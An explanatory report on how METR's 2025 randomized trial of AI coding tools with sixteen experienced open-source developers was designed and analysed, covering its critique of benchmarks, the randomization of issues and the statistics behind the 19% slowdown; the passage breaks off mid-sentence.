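# How METR's 2025 randomized trial of AI coding tools was designed

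## Why METR chose a randomized trial over a benchmark

METR's 2025 developer productivity trial tested whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. Sixteen open-source developers worked through 246 real tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use the AI tools of February to June 2025.

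METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and whether they could cause a catastrophe. Joel Becker and Nate Rush designed, ran and led the trial. Beth Barnes gave feedback and guidance, and David Rein contributed substantially to the writing and framing.

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files that anyone can read and copy. The project's maintainers are contributors who look after the code and decide what to add. An issue is a single piece of work, such as a bug fix or a new feature. A developer who finishes an issue submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which another developer usually reviews before merging it. When the developers in the trial could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands.

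Researchers usually measure an AI system with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that is typically scored automatically. METR builds benchmarks itself, but for this project it ran a randomized controlled trial (RCT), an experiment in which chance decides which cases get the treatment, so that the groups differ systematically only in the treatment. In this trial, the cases were issues and the treatment was permission to use AI.

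### What METR wanted to know

METR told prospective participants in their instructions that it wanted to know when models might "greatly speed up AI R&D work". If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up the research again, and METR wanted advance warning of that loop. Maintainers of open-source projects are a rough stand-in for engineers at AI companies. The eligibility rules treated relevance to AI research as desirable but not required, though some of the repositories, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, are standard tools in the field.

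The worry has since become much less hypothetical. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

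### The case against benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark at the time, is a good example of what METR was reacting to. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes 500 tasks, each drawn from a real issue in one of 12 Python repositories. The model receives the issue's description and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. A program then grades the patch, so nobody has to read the code. According to Epoch AI, it runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

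According to METR's instructions, scores of this kind don't measure how much a model speeds up an engineer at work, which METR took to be the main real-world use of AI. Benchmark tasks also tend to be self-contained. A newcomer can understand them without knowing the project's history, and they rarely require talking to anyone. In the conference talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) said that such tasks leave out the mess that comes from large repositories and from work that interacts with the outside world.

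The absence of a human may also make a model look less useful on a benchmark than it is. To let a model work alone, researchers must build a scaffold, the software that passes the model its instructions and carries out its commands. Models sometimes get stuck on a trivial fault in the scaffold that a person would notice and help them get past.

Human baselines are a subtler problem. METR's own "time horizon" rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. Those experts know their field but are new to the task, and Becker compared them to a skilled engineer in the first days of a job. Suppose, hypothetically, that a bug takes such a newcomer three hours and the project's maintainer 30 minutes. An AI tool that needs an hour of prompting and checking would save the newcomer two hours but slow the maintainer down by 30 minutes,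 and a baseline set by newcomers would miss that slowdown.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. METR's instructions attribute this to the small gap between a model that can make any progress on a task and one that does it almost perfectly. Later events have supported this argument. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company no longer considered the benchmark a useful measure. The top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then audited the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.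 METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even METR's own expanded time-horizon suite "nearly saturated".

Unlike a benchmark score, a speedup has no ceiling. If an issue takes two hours without AI and one hour with it, the developer is twice as fast. A better tool might cut the hour to 40 minutes, a factor of three, and a still better one to 24 minutes, a factor of five. Becker used a similar progression to explain the appeal of measuring productivity. Measuring speedup also works for quite weak models, which can give a human some help long before they can finish a task alone. It can also show that a tool made its user slower, as happened in the trial, which a benchmark cannot record.

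### Why earlier productivity studies left the question open

Others had measured programmers with and without AI before METR did. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers in 2022 for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) and gave a random 45 of them GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Everyone had to write the same toy web server in JavaScript. It only had to read a request as text and return the right response as text, without handling network traffic. Participants could see the twelve tests used to check their code, and timing stopped when a submission first passed all twelve. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the other group's 161.

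The timing is clean and the difference is large. But the task resembles little of what professional developers do, and Becker and colleagues add that models have probably seen many simple web servers in their training data. Nor did anyone have to accept the code into a project and live with it. Peng and colleagues themselves say that they chose a standardized task for precision, and that they did not examine code quality. Two later studies kept the artificial tasks and also found gains: Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, and Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*

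Other researchers studied developers in real workplaces, but they measured output with counts that AI can raise without more work getting done. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, randomized access to AI among working developers and counted pull requests. Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and labour productivity*, and Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2025), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, counted code or commits, the batches of changes that developers save as they go. All three studies found higher counts with AI.

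Suppose a developer has to add a date filter to a search page and document it. Without AI, this takes two hours and produces one pull request of 60 lines. With AI, it still takes two hours, but the developer submits the filter and the documentation separately, and the code is wordier, at 90 lines for the same behaviour. Pull requests have doubled and lines of code have risen by half, but users get the same feature in the same time. Randomizing who gets the AI doesn't fix this problem, which comes from what the researchers count.

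METR addressed this by having developers write down each issue before the random draw, then measuring how long it took to complete. In the invented case, the issue reads "add a date filter, with documentation", the recorded time includes both pull requests, and the measured effect of AI is zero. Splitting up work therefore no longer counts as higher productivity. The protection is partial, because a developer can still do a more or less thorough job on the same issue.

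Becker and colleagues set the studies side by side in an appendix:

| Study | Result with AI | Model at least at GPT-4's level | Real tasks | Experienced developers on familiar code | Outcome fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 56% faster | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weber and colleagues | 65% more requirements met per unit of time | No | No | No | Yes |
| Paradis and colleagues | 21% faster | Not reported | No | No | Yes |
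| Cui and colleagues | 26% more output | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | 55% more output | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yeverechyahu and colleagues | 37% more output | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| METR's trial | 19% slower | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper is slightly inconsistent here, since its main text gives the gains in the field studies as 14% to 51%. METR also chose the columns, and a column for the number of participants would have made the trial look less favorable. Still, the pattern in the last three columns is real. The earlier studies had either a fixed outcome or real tasks, but not both.

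Asking developers how much time AI saved them would have been cheaper than a trial or a benchmark, but it would have given the wrong answer. METR's participants overestimated the benefit, believing afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time. The freelancers in Peng's study underestimated it, putting the gain at 35% when the measured gain was 55.8%.

### Automatic scoring against human judgment

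A month after the trial came out, METR tested one of its complaints about benchmarks. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 covers 18 issues from two of the trial's repositories: 15 from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Each issue had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the same issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without human help. It checked the results with tests that the agent had not seen, written by the human author of the original fix. METR staff then read a sample of the pull requests to judge whether a maintainer could merge them without substantial further work.

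The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. Staff reviewed 15 pull requests, one per task, and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to complete the average issue from scratch.

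In one example, the agent had to write a function that splits text without breaking up an emoji or an accented letter. Its code passed all 26 tests, and METR considered it functionally identical to the maintainer's. But it was wordier than necessary, ignored a helper function the project already had, and lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

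Four passing pull requests are too few to support a rate. The reviewers were METR staff who compared the agent's work with the human version, and they called their own repair times very rough. Both projects also have strict standards, and the agent's scaffold was basic. The exercise does show how benchmark and trial results can both be true, since developers in the trial had to supply whatever the tests would have missed. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour, yet developers using such models on tasks of about that length became slower.

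In March 2026 a larger review followed, this time by project maintainers. Four of them, from three SWE-bench projects, looked at 296 AI-written contributions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR (2026) concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that passed the automatic tests, after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency. This was a much better result than the earlier none out of four. METR does not call the rejection rate a fundamental limit, since the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would.

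Automatic scoring sometimes overstates a model's ability and sometimes understates it. For example, OpenAI has pointed out that tests written for one particular fix can reject another that works equally well.

### What benchmarks do better

The main advantage of benchmarks is that they are affordable. Tests are reusable and quick, as METR acknowledges, and researchers can score a new model on hundreds of tasks within days of its release. They can also run last year's model and this year's on identical tasks and compare them directly. In a trial with human developers, a maintainer can't do the same issue once with AI and once without and come to it fresh both times.

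A trial is slower than a benchmark. Most of METR's issues date from February and March 2025, and AI companies had released newer models by the time METR published in July. A trial is also expensive. METR paid developers $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours of work, so their pay alone came to about $74,000. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised the trial for using current tools on large real codebases, and thought it unfair to expect every study to spend that much. Even at that cost, the trial had only 16 developers and its estimate had wide error bars, which METR (2026) gives as 2% to 39%. The result is also specific to its setting, in which experts worked on old and complicated code that they knew well.

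Benchmarks also suit part of METR's original question better. A trial of this kind measures how fast people work with an AI tool. If AI systems start doing research without a human operator, that speed matters less than how much the systems can do alone.

A benchmark also doesn't have to rely on automatic scoring. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest capability tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the new suite includes open-ended work for people to judge. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR, and the staff found none of them useful.

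## How developers and issues were chosen and AI access assigned

METR needed programmers who knew a large project well and had a backlog of real work to do on it. It started with its professional networks, posted in the Reddit communities r/Python and r/MachineLearning, and searched GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. The search covered the 250 most popular repositories and others tagged with terms such as "llm" or "deep-learning". METR dropped contributors who had made fewer than five commits in the previous three months and emailed the rest.

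Applicants needed a year of professional experience and six months as an active maintainer. Their repository needed at least 3,000 lines of human-written code and 500 stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them. METR could waive the star requirement after reviewing the code.

Fifty-one developers filled in an interest form, and METR selected about 20 who had contributed substantially to their project and had time to take part. Several left early for reasons that Becker and colleagues describe as unrelated to the study. METR also stopped collecting work from two developers whose project had paused development indefinitely and from one who had cheated widely in the first set of issues. It paid all three in full and excluded their issues, which left 16 developers in the results.

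Developers committed to at least 20 hours of work, with a limit of around 40, at $150 an hour. METR decided against a bonus for each finished issue because it could encourage developers to rush or split their work into smaller pieces.

### The developers and their projects

The developers in the trial were far more experienced than the entry rules required. On average, they had worked on their repository for five years, more than half of its lifetime, and had made 1,500 commits to it. Becker says they ranked, on average, about third among their project's contributors.

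The 16 developers worked on 14 repositories, which averaged 23,000 stars and 1.1 million lines of code. Three repositories are anonymous. The others include GHC, the main compiler for Haskell, and scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python.

| Repository | Stars | Lines of code | AI-allowed issues | AI-disallowed issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stdlib | 5,288 | 8 million | 20 | 19 |
| mito | 2,479 | 700,000 | 13 | 11 |
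| GHC | 3,144 | 1 million | 8 | 12 |
| Cabal | 1,679 | 300,000 | 11 | 8 |
| flair | 14,234 | 60,000 | 12 | 5 |
| jsdom | 21,128 | 1 million | 8 | 9 |
| hypothesis | 7,939 | 100,000 | 11 | 6 |
| trieve | 2,380 | 800,000 | 10 | 5 |
| scikit-learn | 62,760 | 400,000 | 4 | 7 |
| gpt-neox | 7,266 | 100,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Transformers | 147,403 | 2 million | 1 | 1 |
| Three anonymous repositories | | | 33 | 22 |

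Two repositories raise the averages. The stdlib repository contains more than half of all the code, and Transformers has far more stars than any other project but supplied only two issues. Seven of the 14 repositories have fewer than 5,300 stars, and those seven supplied 144 of the 246 issues.

Some developers also completed far more issues than others. One completed 28, while the Transformers developer completed two. The five who completed the most account for 112 issues, or 46% of the total, so the trial's average depends heavily on how a few people work.

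### Issue lists and forecasts

Each developer listed at least ten issues, enough for 20 to 40 hours of work. Each entry had a short description, a label such as "bug fix" or "refactor" (a reorganization of code that leaves its behaviour unchanged), and two time estimates. METR wanted each issue to take less than four hours, ideally two or less, and asked developers to break up larger ones where they reasonably could. The average forecast without AI was close to two hours, though some issues were well above that.

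About half the issues were not on the project's own tracker, and METR tracked those separately. They were still work that the developers wanted to contribute, and the finished code went through the project's usual submission and review. Philipp Burckhardt, a statistician and stdlib developer, took part in the trial with a colleague. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, he describes their issues as a mix of new mathematical and text functions, rules that automatically enforce the project's coding standards, other automation and bug fixes.

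Before they knew which condition an issue would be assigned to, developers made two estimates of how long it would take, one without any AI tools and one using AI to the best of their ability. In February 2026, METR described letting developers choose their own tasks before randomization as a novel feature of the trial.

The order matters because a developer who already knew that AI was available might define a bigger task or one that suited the tools. In *Not So Fast*, written with early access to METR's study, Newman (2025) points out that developers in the field experiment by Cui and colleagues chose their tasks after learning whether they would have AI.

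The order matters for the forecasts too, since METR's analysis uses the forecast without AI to measure how hard an issue is. Suppose a bug takes an hour to fix with or without AI, and the developer would forecast an hour if asked in advance. After learning that AI is allowed, the same developer might feel optimistic and forecast 45 minutes both with and without it. The hour of work would then look like an overrun of a third on an AI-allowed issue, although AI made no difference. Collecting forecasts before the draw prevents this. Developers often underestimate their work, but as Newman notes, errors made before the draw should cancel out between the two conditions.

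### The draw

Each developer sent the finished list to METR, which ran a simulated fair coin flip for each issue and returned the list in two groups. Developers could then do the issues in any order, but they committed to finishing all of them.

METR initially used a different method, block randomization, for 25 early issues. In this method, researchers divide cases into small groups and assign a fixed share of each group to each condition. A block of ten can guarantee an even split, while ten coin flips could easily come out seven to three. If the cases within a block are also similar, the two conditions are better matched from the start and the estimate is more precise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends block randomization for any trial with fewer than 500 participants, after grouping them by expertise and experience with AI.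 METR stopped using it because the developers' lists of issues were too short for it to work. It kept the 25 issues in the results, and leaving them out changes the slowdown only from 19% to 20%.

Developers completed 136 AI-allowed issues and 110 AI-disallowed ones. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten (p = 0.10). The imbalance is unremarkable, and it barely reduces the trial's precision. Some individual developers had much less even splits. One had 12 AI-allowed issues and five AI-disallowed ones, and another had nine and two.

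It matters more whether the two groups of issues were equally difficult. Developers' forecasts of how long the work would take without AI averaged 116 minutes for AI-allowed issues and 106 minutes for AI-disallowed ones (p = 0.28). Becker and colleagues take this as a sign of successful randomization, and chance would often produce a gap of this size. But the AI-allowed issues were still forecast to take about 9% longer, which is a large difference compared with the measured slowdown of 19%. A plain comparison of average times would have attributed this difference to AI, so the analysis adjusts for the forecasts.

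### Why METR randomized issues instead of people

AI access was randomized for each issue, so every developer worked both with and without AI. Burckhardt describes this as comparing each developer with themselves, so that typing speed and knowledge of the project have little effect on the comparison. If eight developers had been given AI for the whole study and the other eight none, the result would have depended on who was in each group, because there were so few people. If the two or three fastest programmers had all been given AI, the tools would have looked better than they were, and adding more issues would not have corrected this.

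A standard formula shows how much is at stake. Randomizing whole people instead of issues multiplies the variance of the estimate by about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of issues per developer and ρ is the share of the variation in completion times that comes from differences between developers. In METR's trial, m was about 15.4. If ρ were 0.2, an invented but plausible figure, the variance would be nearly four times as large, and the 246 issues would carry about as much information as 63 independent ones. The margin of error would roughly double. Around the same central estimate, it would stretch from about a 12% speedup to a slowdown of about 60%, and the trial could not have told whether AI helped or hurt.

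The real gain was probably smaller, because slow developers also tend to forecast longer times, so adjusting for forecasts already removes much of the difference between people. Becker and colleagues found that after this adjustment, differences between developers explained very little more of the variation in completion times. But METR could not have counted on this in advance, and even a ρ of 0.05 would have reduced the 246 issues to the equivalent of about 143.

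When everyone works in both conditions, work done under one can influence later work under the other, which is called a carryover effect. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) describes an experiment in which each participant does one task with Copilot's suggestions and one without. Its designers varied the order and added a 15-minute break to limit carryover. METR's developers could mix AI-allowed and AI-disallowed issues over weeks. One reported that Cursor had found a helper function for tests that the developer "didn't even know existed". A developer who learns of such a function on an AI-allowed issue can use it on a later AI-disallowed one, which then also benefits from AI.

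METR has since considered randomizing by developer in future studies. It expects this would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but would also reduce statistical power and worsen the problem of who agrees to take part. Developers who are reluctant to give up AI on half of their issues would be more reluctant to give it up on all of them.

### What each condition allowed

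On AI-disallowed issues, developers could not use any generative AI. This ruled out chatbots, coding agents and autocomplete based on a language model, such as GitHub Copilot, which can write whole lines of code. Developers could still use ordinary autocomplete, which completes names that already exist in the code, such as a function called "add_two_numbers". They could also use search engines, although some of them use AI behind the scenes.

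On AI-allowed issues, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they did not expect AI to help. The trial therefore estimates the effect of having access to AI. Requiring developers to use AI even for one-line fixes would have been unrealistic, because few people work that way.

An issue assigned to the AI-allowed group stays there even if the developer never uses AI on it. This practice is called intention-to-treat analysis, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it as the main analysis for trials of this kind. Sorting issues by whether developers used AI would undo the randomization. Developers may well skip AI on trivial fixes, and moving those fixes into the other group would make work without AI look faster than it is.

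Developers usually used AI when they were allowed to. METR had people label screen recordings of the developers' work, and only 16.4% of the 44 usable recordings of AI-allowed issues showed no prompting of a model. That figure doesn't count AI autocomplete, which developers used on the great majority of AI-allowed issues.

The slowdown is also harder to explain because AI use was optional. Having the option could not slow down a developer who used AI only when it saved time, and Becker at first suspected that something was wrong with the experiment. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism is part of the explanation, since it may have led developers to keep using AI when it was slowing them down.

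### Tools and training

METR bought subscriptions to Cursor Pro, the paid version of the editor, for 13 of the developers. The other three already had their own. Cursor is a modified version of Visual Studio Code, the most widely used code editor, which all the developers had some experience with. While 93% had used AI tools like ChatGPT, only 44% had used Cursor.

Every developer had a 30-minute onboarding call covering Cursor and record-keeping. They practised on their own code by opening Cursor's agent, giving it a relevant file and asking for a change. METR considered them trained once they could prompt the agent, accept its edits and undo them, which takes less skill than using the tool well. METR followed up with optional 15-minute calls and occasional emailed tips, such as a reminder to point the agent to the right files.

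Burckhardt had tried Cursor only briefly before the trial, but he found it straightforward and doubts that his inexperience played a major role in the result. He admits he may have been "a bit overeager" to use AI on every issue where it was allowed.

Developers chose their own models, mostly Anthropic's. In the labelled recordings, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 34% of AI-allowed issues and its "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering, on 25%. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23% and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 11%. These were leading models at the time.

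### One issue from start to finish

One of the stdlib issues was about a function that splits text into sentences. The function split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three sentences, the first containing the greeting and one exclamation mark, and the other two containing one exclamation mark each. It split "what??" into two.

The developer described the bug with examples and forecast that fixing it would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip then assigned the issue to the AI-disallowed condition. The developer fixed the bug without AI, submitted a pull request with a link to the screen recording, and reported 24 minutes of work before review and none after.

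The developer finished the fix in 24 minutes, against a forecast of 60. Nobody knows how long the same developer would have needed with AI. It might have been 15 minutes or 50, so this issue alone can't show whether AI would have helped or slowed the work. It counts as one AI-disallowed completion time, to be compared with its forecast.

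## How completion time was measured and the slowdown estimated

Every completion time in the trial is a developer's own record of active working time. For example, the developer who fixed the sentence-splitting bug reported 24 minutes of work, and METR used that number without adjusting it. Developers recorded their time in two parts. The first covers understanding the issue, writing the code, testing it and submitting the pull request. The second covers work after a review, such as making requested changes or resolving conflicts with code that someone else had added in the meantime.

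Becker and colleagues told developers to count only the time they spent working, not waiting. For example, 2.5 hours of work spread over a week counted as 2.5 hours, and 20 minutes of changes after a three-day wait for a reviewer counted as 20 minutes. Waiting time depends mostly on how busy the reviewer is, so including it could have obscured any effect of AI. Work after the review had to count because otherwise a developer could submit rough AI-written code, leave the repairs until a reviewer complained, and appear to have saved time.

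Self-reported times are reliable only if developers can tell when they are working on an issue. In METR's later trial, some developers told METR this was hard because they did other work while an AI agent was running.

### Missing review times

When the study ended, the pull requests for 27 issues, about one in nine, had not been reviewed. METR knew how long the developer had worked up to each pull request but not how much work would follow. It filled in (imputed) the missing time with the average for that condition, which was 15 minutes for AI-allowed issues and nine minutes for AI-disallowed ones.

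Imputation could distort the estimate if the unreviewed issues were unusual. There is no obvious sign that they were, since they were evenly balanced between the conditions and had similar forecasts. Becker and colleagues also tested the estimate by imputing an hour for every missing time in one condition and zero in the other, and then the reverse. The estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

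The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on the imputation, but its statistical significance might. With the same margin of error, a 14% slowdown would have an interval from about −2% to +33%, which includes zero. But a slowdown that small requires assuming an hour of review work, which is implausible because it is four times the average even on AI-allowed issues.

In *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a guide to METR's public dataset, Reinhart (2025) writes that METR only collected post-review time from halfway through the study. This is hard to reconcile with only 27 values being missing. Becker and colleagues describe two other variables this way, the developers' ratings of how familiar an issue was and how much reference material it needed, so Reinhart may have attached the note to the wrong column.

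### What the screen recordings checked

METR asked developers to record their screens on every issue. Becker and colleagues had people watch 128 of the recordings and label what the developer was doing, timing each activity to within about ten seconds. The recordings they watched totalled 143 hours, or 29% of all the time developers worked. The labellers had to be programmers who had used Cursor's AI tools. They chose from 27 categories, such as writing code, reading documentation and waiting for an AI response. METR planned to check a tenth of their work and offered a $250 bonus for accurate timing.

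The 19% estimate uses the self-reported times for all 246 issues and none of these labels. METR used the recordings to check those times and whether developers followed the rules, and to see how developers spent their time.

For that last purpose, METR removed issues on which a developer had cheated, recordings that were broken for more than 10% of their length, and issues where the recording's length and the self-reported time differed by more than 20%. This left 84 hours of footage across 74 recordings, 44 of AI-allowed issues and 30 of AI-disallowed ones.

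The labelled sample leans towards quick jobs because labellers took the shorter recordings first so they could finish more of them. The 128 labelled recordings average just over an hour, while the average issue took about two hours. Many developers also didn't record small fixes after a review, so that work is underrepresented.

Becker and colleagues found a slowdown of 25% using the length of the recordings and 24% using self-reports on the same issues. The agreement between these estimates matters more than the accuracy of individual self-reports, which can be wrong without biasing the result. If every developer overstated every time by 10%, the ratio between the conditions would stay the same. The estimate would be biased only if developers misreported times differently when AI was allowed, and there is no sign of that in the recordings. The check would be weaker if it covered only recordings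 that had passed the filters, since the two times already agreed to within 20% in those.

Developers used AI in three of the 54 labelled recordings of AI-disallowed issues, at least once apparently by accident. Of the usable recordings of AI-allowed issues, 16.4% showed no prompting. That would be 7.2 of 44 recordings, so the percentage may involve some weighting.

Both kinds of departure make the two conditions more alike and so tend to shrink the measured effect. A standard correction divides the effect by the difference in how often people used AI under the two conditions, roughly 84% minus 6%. On METR's logarithmic scale, this turns a 19% slowdown into one of about 25% for issues where permission determined whether AI was used. The correction assumes that AI access affects completion time only through prompting, which ignores AI autocomplete, and it takes its usage rates from the shorter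 issues. The result is rough evidence that imperfect compliance did not create the slowdown.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and they were idle somewhat more often. If an issue would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, about 11 of those 119 minutes would go to reviewing and cleaning up and about five to waiting, so waiting alone can't explain the 19 extra minutes.

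### From 246 times to one percentage

The quantity METR wanted was the average completion time with AI allowed, divided by the average with AI disallowed, minus one. It estimated this with a regression, which fits the completion times to a formula:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log(F) + ε

T is the completion time of an issue. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, made before the draw. The number δ describes how strongly completion times rise with forecasts, α sets the overall level, and ε is whatever the formula fails to explain about that particular issue. The effect of AI is in β, and

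slowdown = exp(β) − 1

The logarithms make the effect proportional to the time an issue would otherwise take, so a 19% slowdown adds about six minutes to a half-hour issue and 46 minutes to a four-hour one. This is more plausible than adding the same number of minutes to both. Using logarithms also stops a few very long issues from dominating the estimate.

The published figures are enough to recover the estimate of β, which is the logarithm of 1.19, or about 0.174. The 95% interval from +2% to +39% runs from 0.020 to 0.329 on the log scale, and dividing its width by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.079. An outside reanalysis from 2026, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, has nearly the same numbers, 0.174 and 0.080. The estimate is 2.2 standard errors from zero. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 3% of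 the time.

With 136 issues in one condition and 110 in the other, the standard error implies that ε has a standard deviation of about 0.62. A typical issue therefore took between 0.54 and 1.85 times as long as the formula predicted. An effect of 19% is small compared with that variation, and nobody could see it by looking at a handful of issues.

Adjusting for developers' forecasts of completion time reduced the noise in the slowdown estimate. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.59 on issues where AI was disallowed (using forecasts without AI) and 0.64 on issues where it was allowed (using forecasts with AI). If the correlation is also about 0.6 on the log scale, the adjustment improves precision about as much as collecting 50% more issues would.

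### Why the raw difference is larger

Before any adjustment, AI-allowed issues took 34% longer on average than issues where AI was not allowed. Becker and colleagues attribute the gap between this figure and their 19% estimate to the AI-allowed issues being slightly harder. The average forecast of completion time without AI was about 9% higher for those issues. If actual times rise in proportion to forecasts, correcting for that difference (1.34 / 1.09) reduces the slowdown to about 23%.

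The logarithms probably account for the remaining difference from 19%, and perhaps for more than that, because the median forecasts in the two conditions were almost identical. Averaging logarithms gives the longest issues much less weight than an ordinary average does.

This matters for what the 19% means. The number exp(β) equals a ratio of average times only if the errors, ε, follow the same distribution in both conditions. Suppose that AI made completion times less predictable, so that the standard deviation of ε was 0.65 with AI and 0.60 without. These numbers are invented, but they are compatible with the noise in the trial. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, the ratio of averages is

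exp(β + (0.65² − 0.60²)/2)

which is about 1.23. The same β would then mean a 19% slowdown on a typical issue and 23% more hours in total, because the AI-allowed issues that went badly would go very badly. Becker and colleagues checked the errors and found the assumptions reasonable.

METR also tried three other regressions: one without forecasts, one using the forecasts of completion time with AI instead, and one that adds a separate baseline for each developer. METR describes all the results, including the 34%, as similar. Their sizes differ more than that suggests, but every method gave a slowdown.

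Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, was impatient with this kind of checking and suggested that METR could just release a file with columns for developer, condition and time. METR's public dataset has those columns and also the forecasts, which are needed to adjust for the harder issues in the AI-allowed group.

### How much 16 developers can establish

The interval from +2% to +39% uses HC3 standard errors, which allow some issues to be noisier than others but still treat the 246 errors as independent. That may be wrong if, for example, one developer always underestimates and another never does.

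Clustered standard errors allow for one developer's errors being related to each other. Becker and colleagues found that these standard errors gave similar intervals, with or without a correction for the small number of developers. A two-stage bootstrap gave a somewhat wider interval. It simulates thousands of trials by drawing developers at random from the 16, with repeats, and then drawing issues from each of them. Some simulated trials include the same developer three times and leave others out, so the spread of results reflects how much the estimate depends on who took part.

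The confidence interval would include zero if the standard error were only 12% larger. Even with the same standard error, a common adjustment for having just 16 clusters would replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.13, widening the interval to about +0.6% to +41%.

Whether to cluster depends on the question. METR randomized issues but did not pick its developers at random from a larger population. Becker and colleagues argue that clustering isn't necessarily called for when estimating the effect of AI on these 16 people. Anyone treating the 16 as a sample of experienced maintainers should cluster, and should probably look at the bootstrap too.

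The trial provides very little information about individual developers. For a developer with eight AI-allowed issues and seven AI-disallowed ones, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.32 at the noise level calculated above. An estimated slowdown of 19% for that person would be compatible with anything from 36% less time to more than twice as much. METR estimated that 12 of the 16 developers (75%) were slower with AI, but about 11 would be expected to show a slowdown even if AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%. The results are therefore consistent with AI having the same effect on every developer, although they don't rule out real differences.

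Reinhart suggests a hierarchical model for this situation, which gives each developer a separate effect but pulls the noisiest estimates towards the group average. This keeps a developer with only two issues from getting an extreme estimate.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* also estimates what similar trials might find. It assumes that effects differ between trials about as much as they do in medicine and economics. The probability that AI slows developers on average across such trials then falls to between 71% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. This is a useful warning against assuming that other trials would also find a 19% slowdown. But a single trial can't show how much trials differ, so the extra uncertainty comes entirely from medicine and economics. For METR's own trial, the reanalysis leaves the estimate and its interval almost unchanged.

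### What developers and experts expected

| Who | When | Expected or measured change in time | Time without AI divided by time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Before each issue | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers | After the study | 20% less | 1.25 |
| 34 economics experts | During the study | 39% less | 1.63 |
| 54 machine learning experts | During the study | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Measured result | | 19% more | 0.84 |

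The developers' 24% figure comes from their forecasts for individual issues, which averaged about 112 minutes without AI and 85 with it. Their 20% figure comes from an exit survey question that asked them to enter 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if twice as slow and 1 if it had made no difference. METR weighted the answers by how many issues each developer had completed. Because the two figures were measured differently, the small drop from 24% to 20% may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

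Developers were wrong about AI's overall effect on completion time, but the correlations show that they had a fair idea of which issues would take longest. They also had some sense of where AI would help. METR found no slowdown on issues where developers expected AI to save at least a third of the time, though it cautions that the trial is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

The economists were mainly academics and PhD students, while the machine learning experts included both academics and people from leading AI companies. All of them received a description of the trial, including the repositories and the developers' experience with AI, while METR was still collecting data and did not know the result. None of the machine learning experts predicted a slowdown.

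METR paid the experts according to their accuracy. They had to predict the ratio in the last column of the table, and each received

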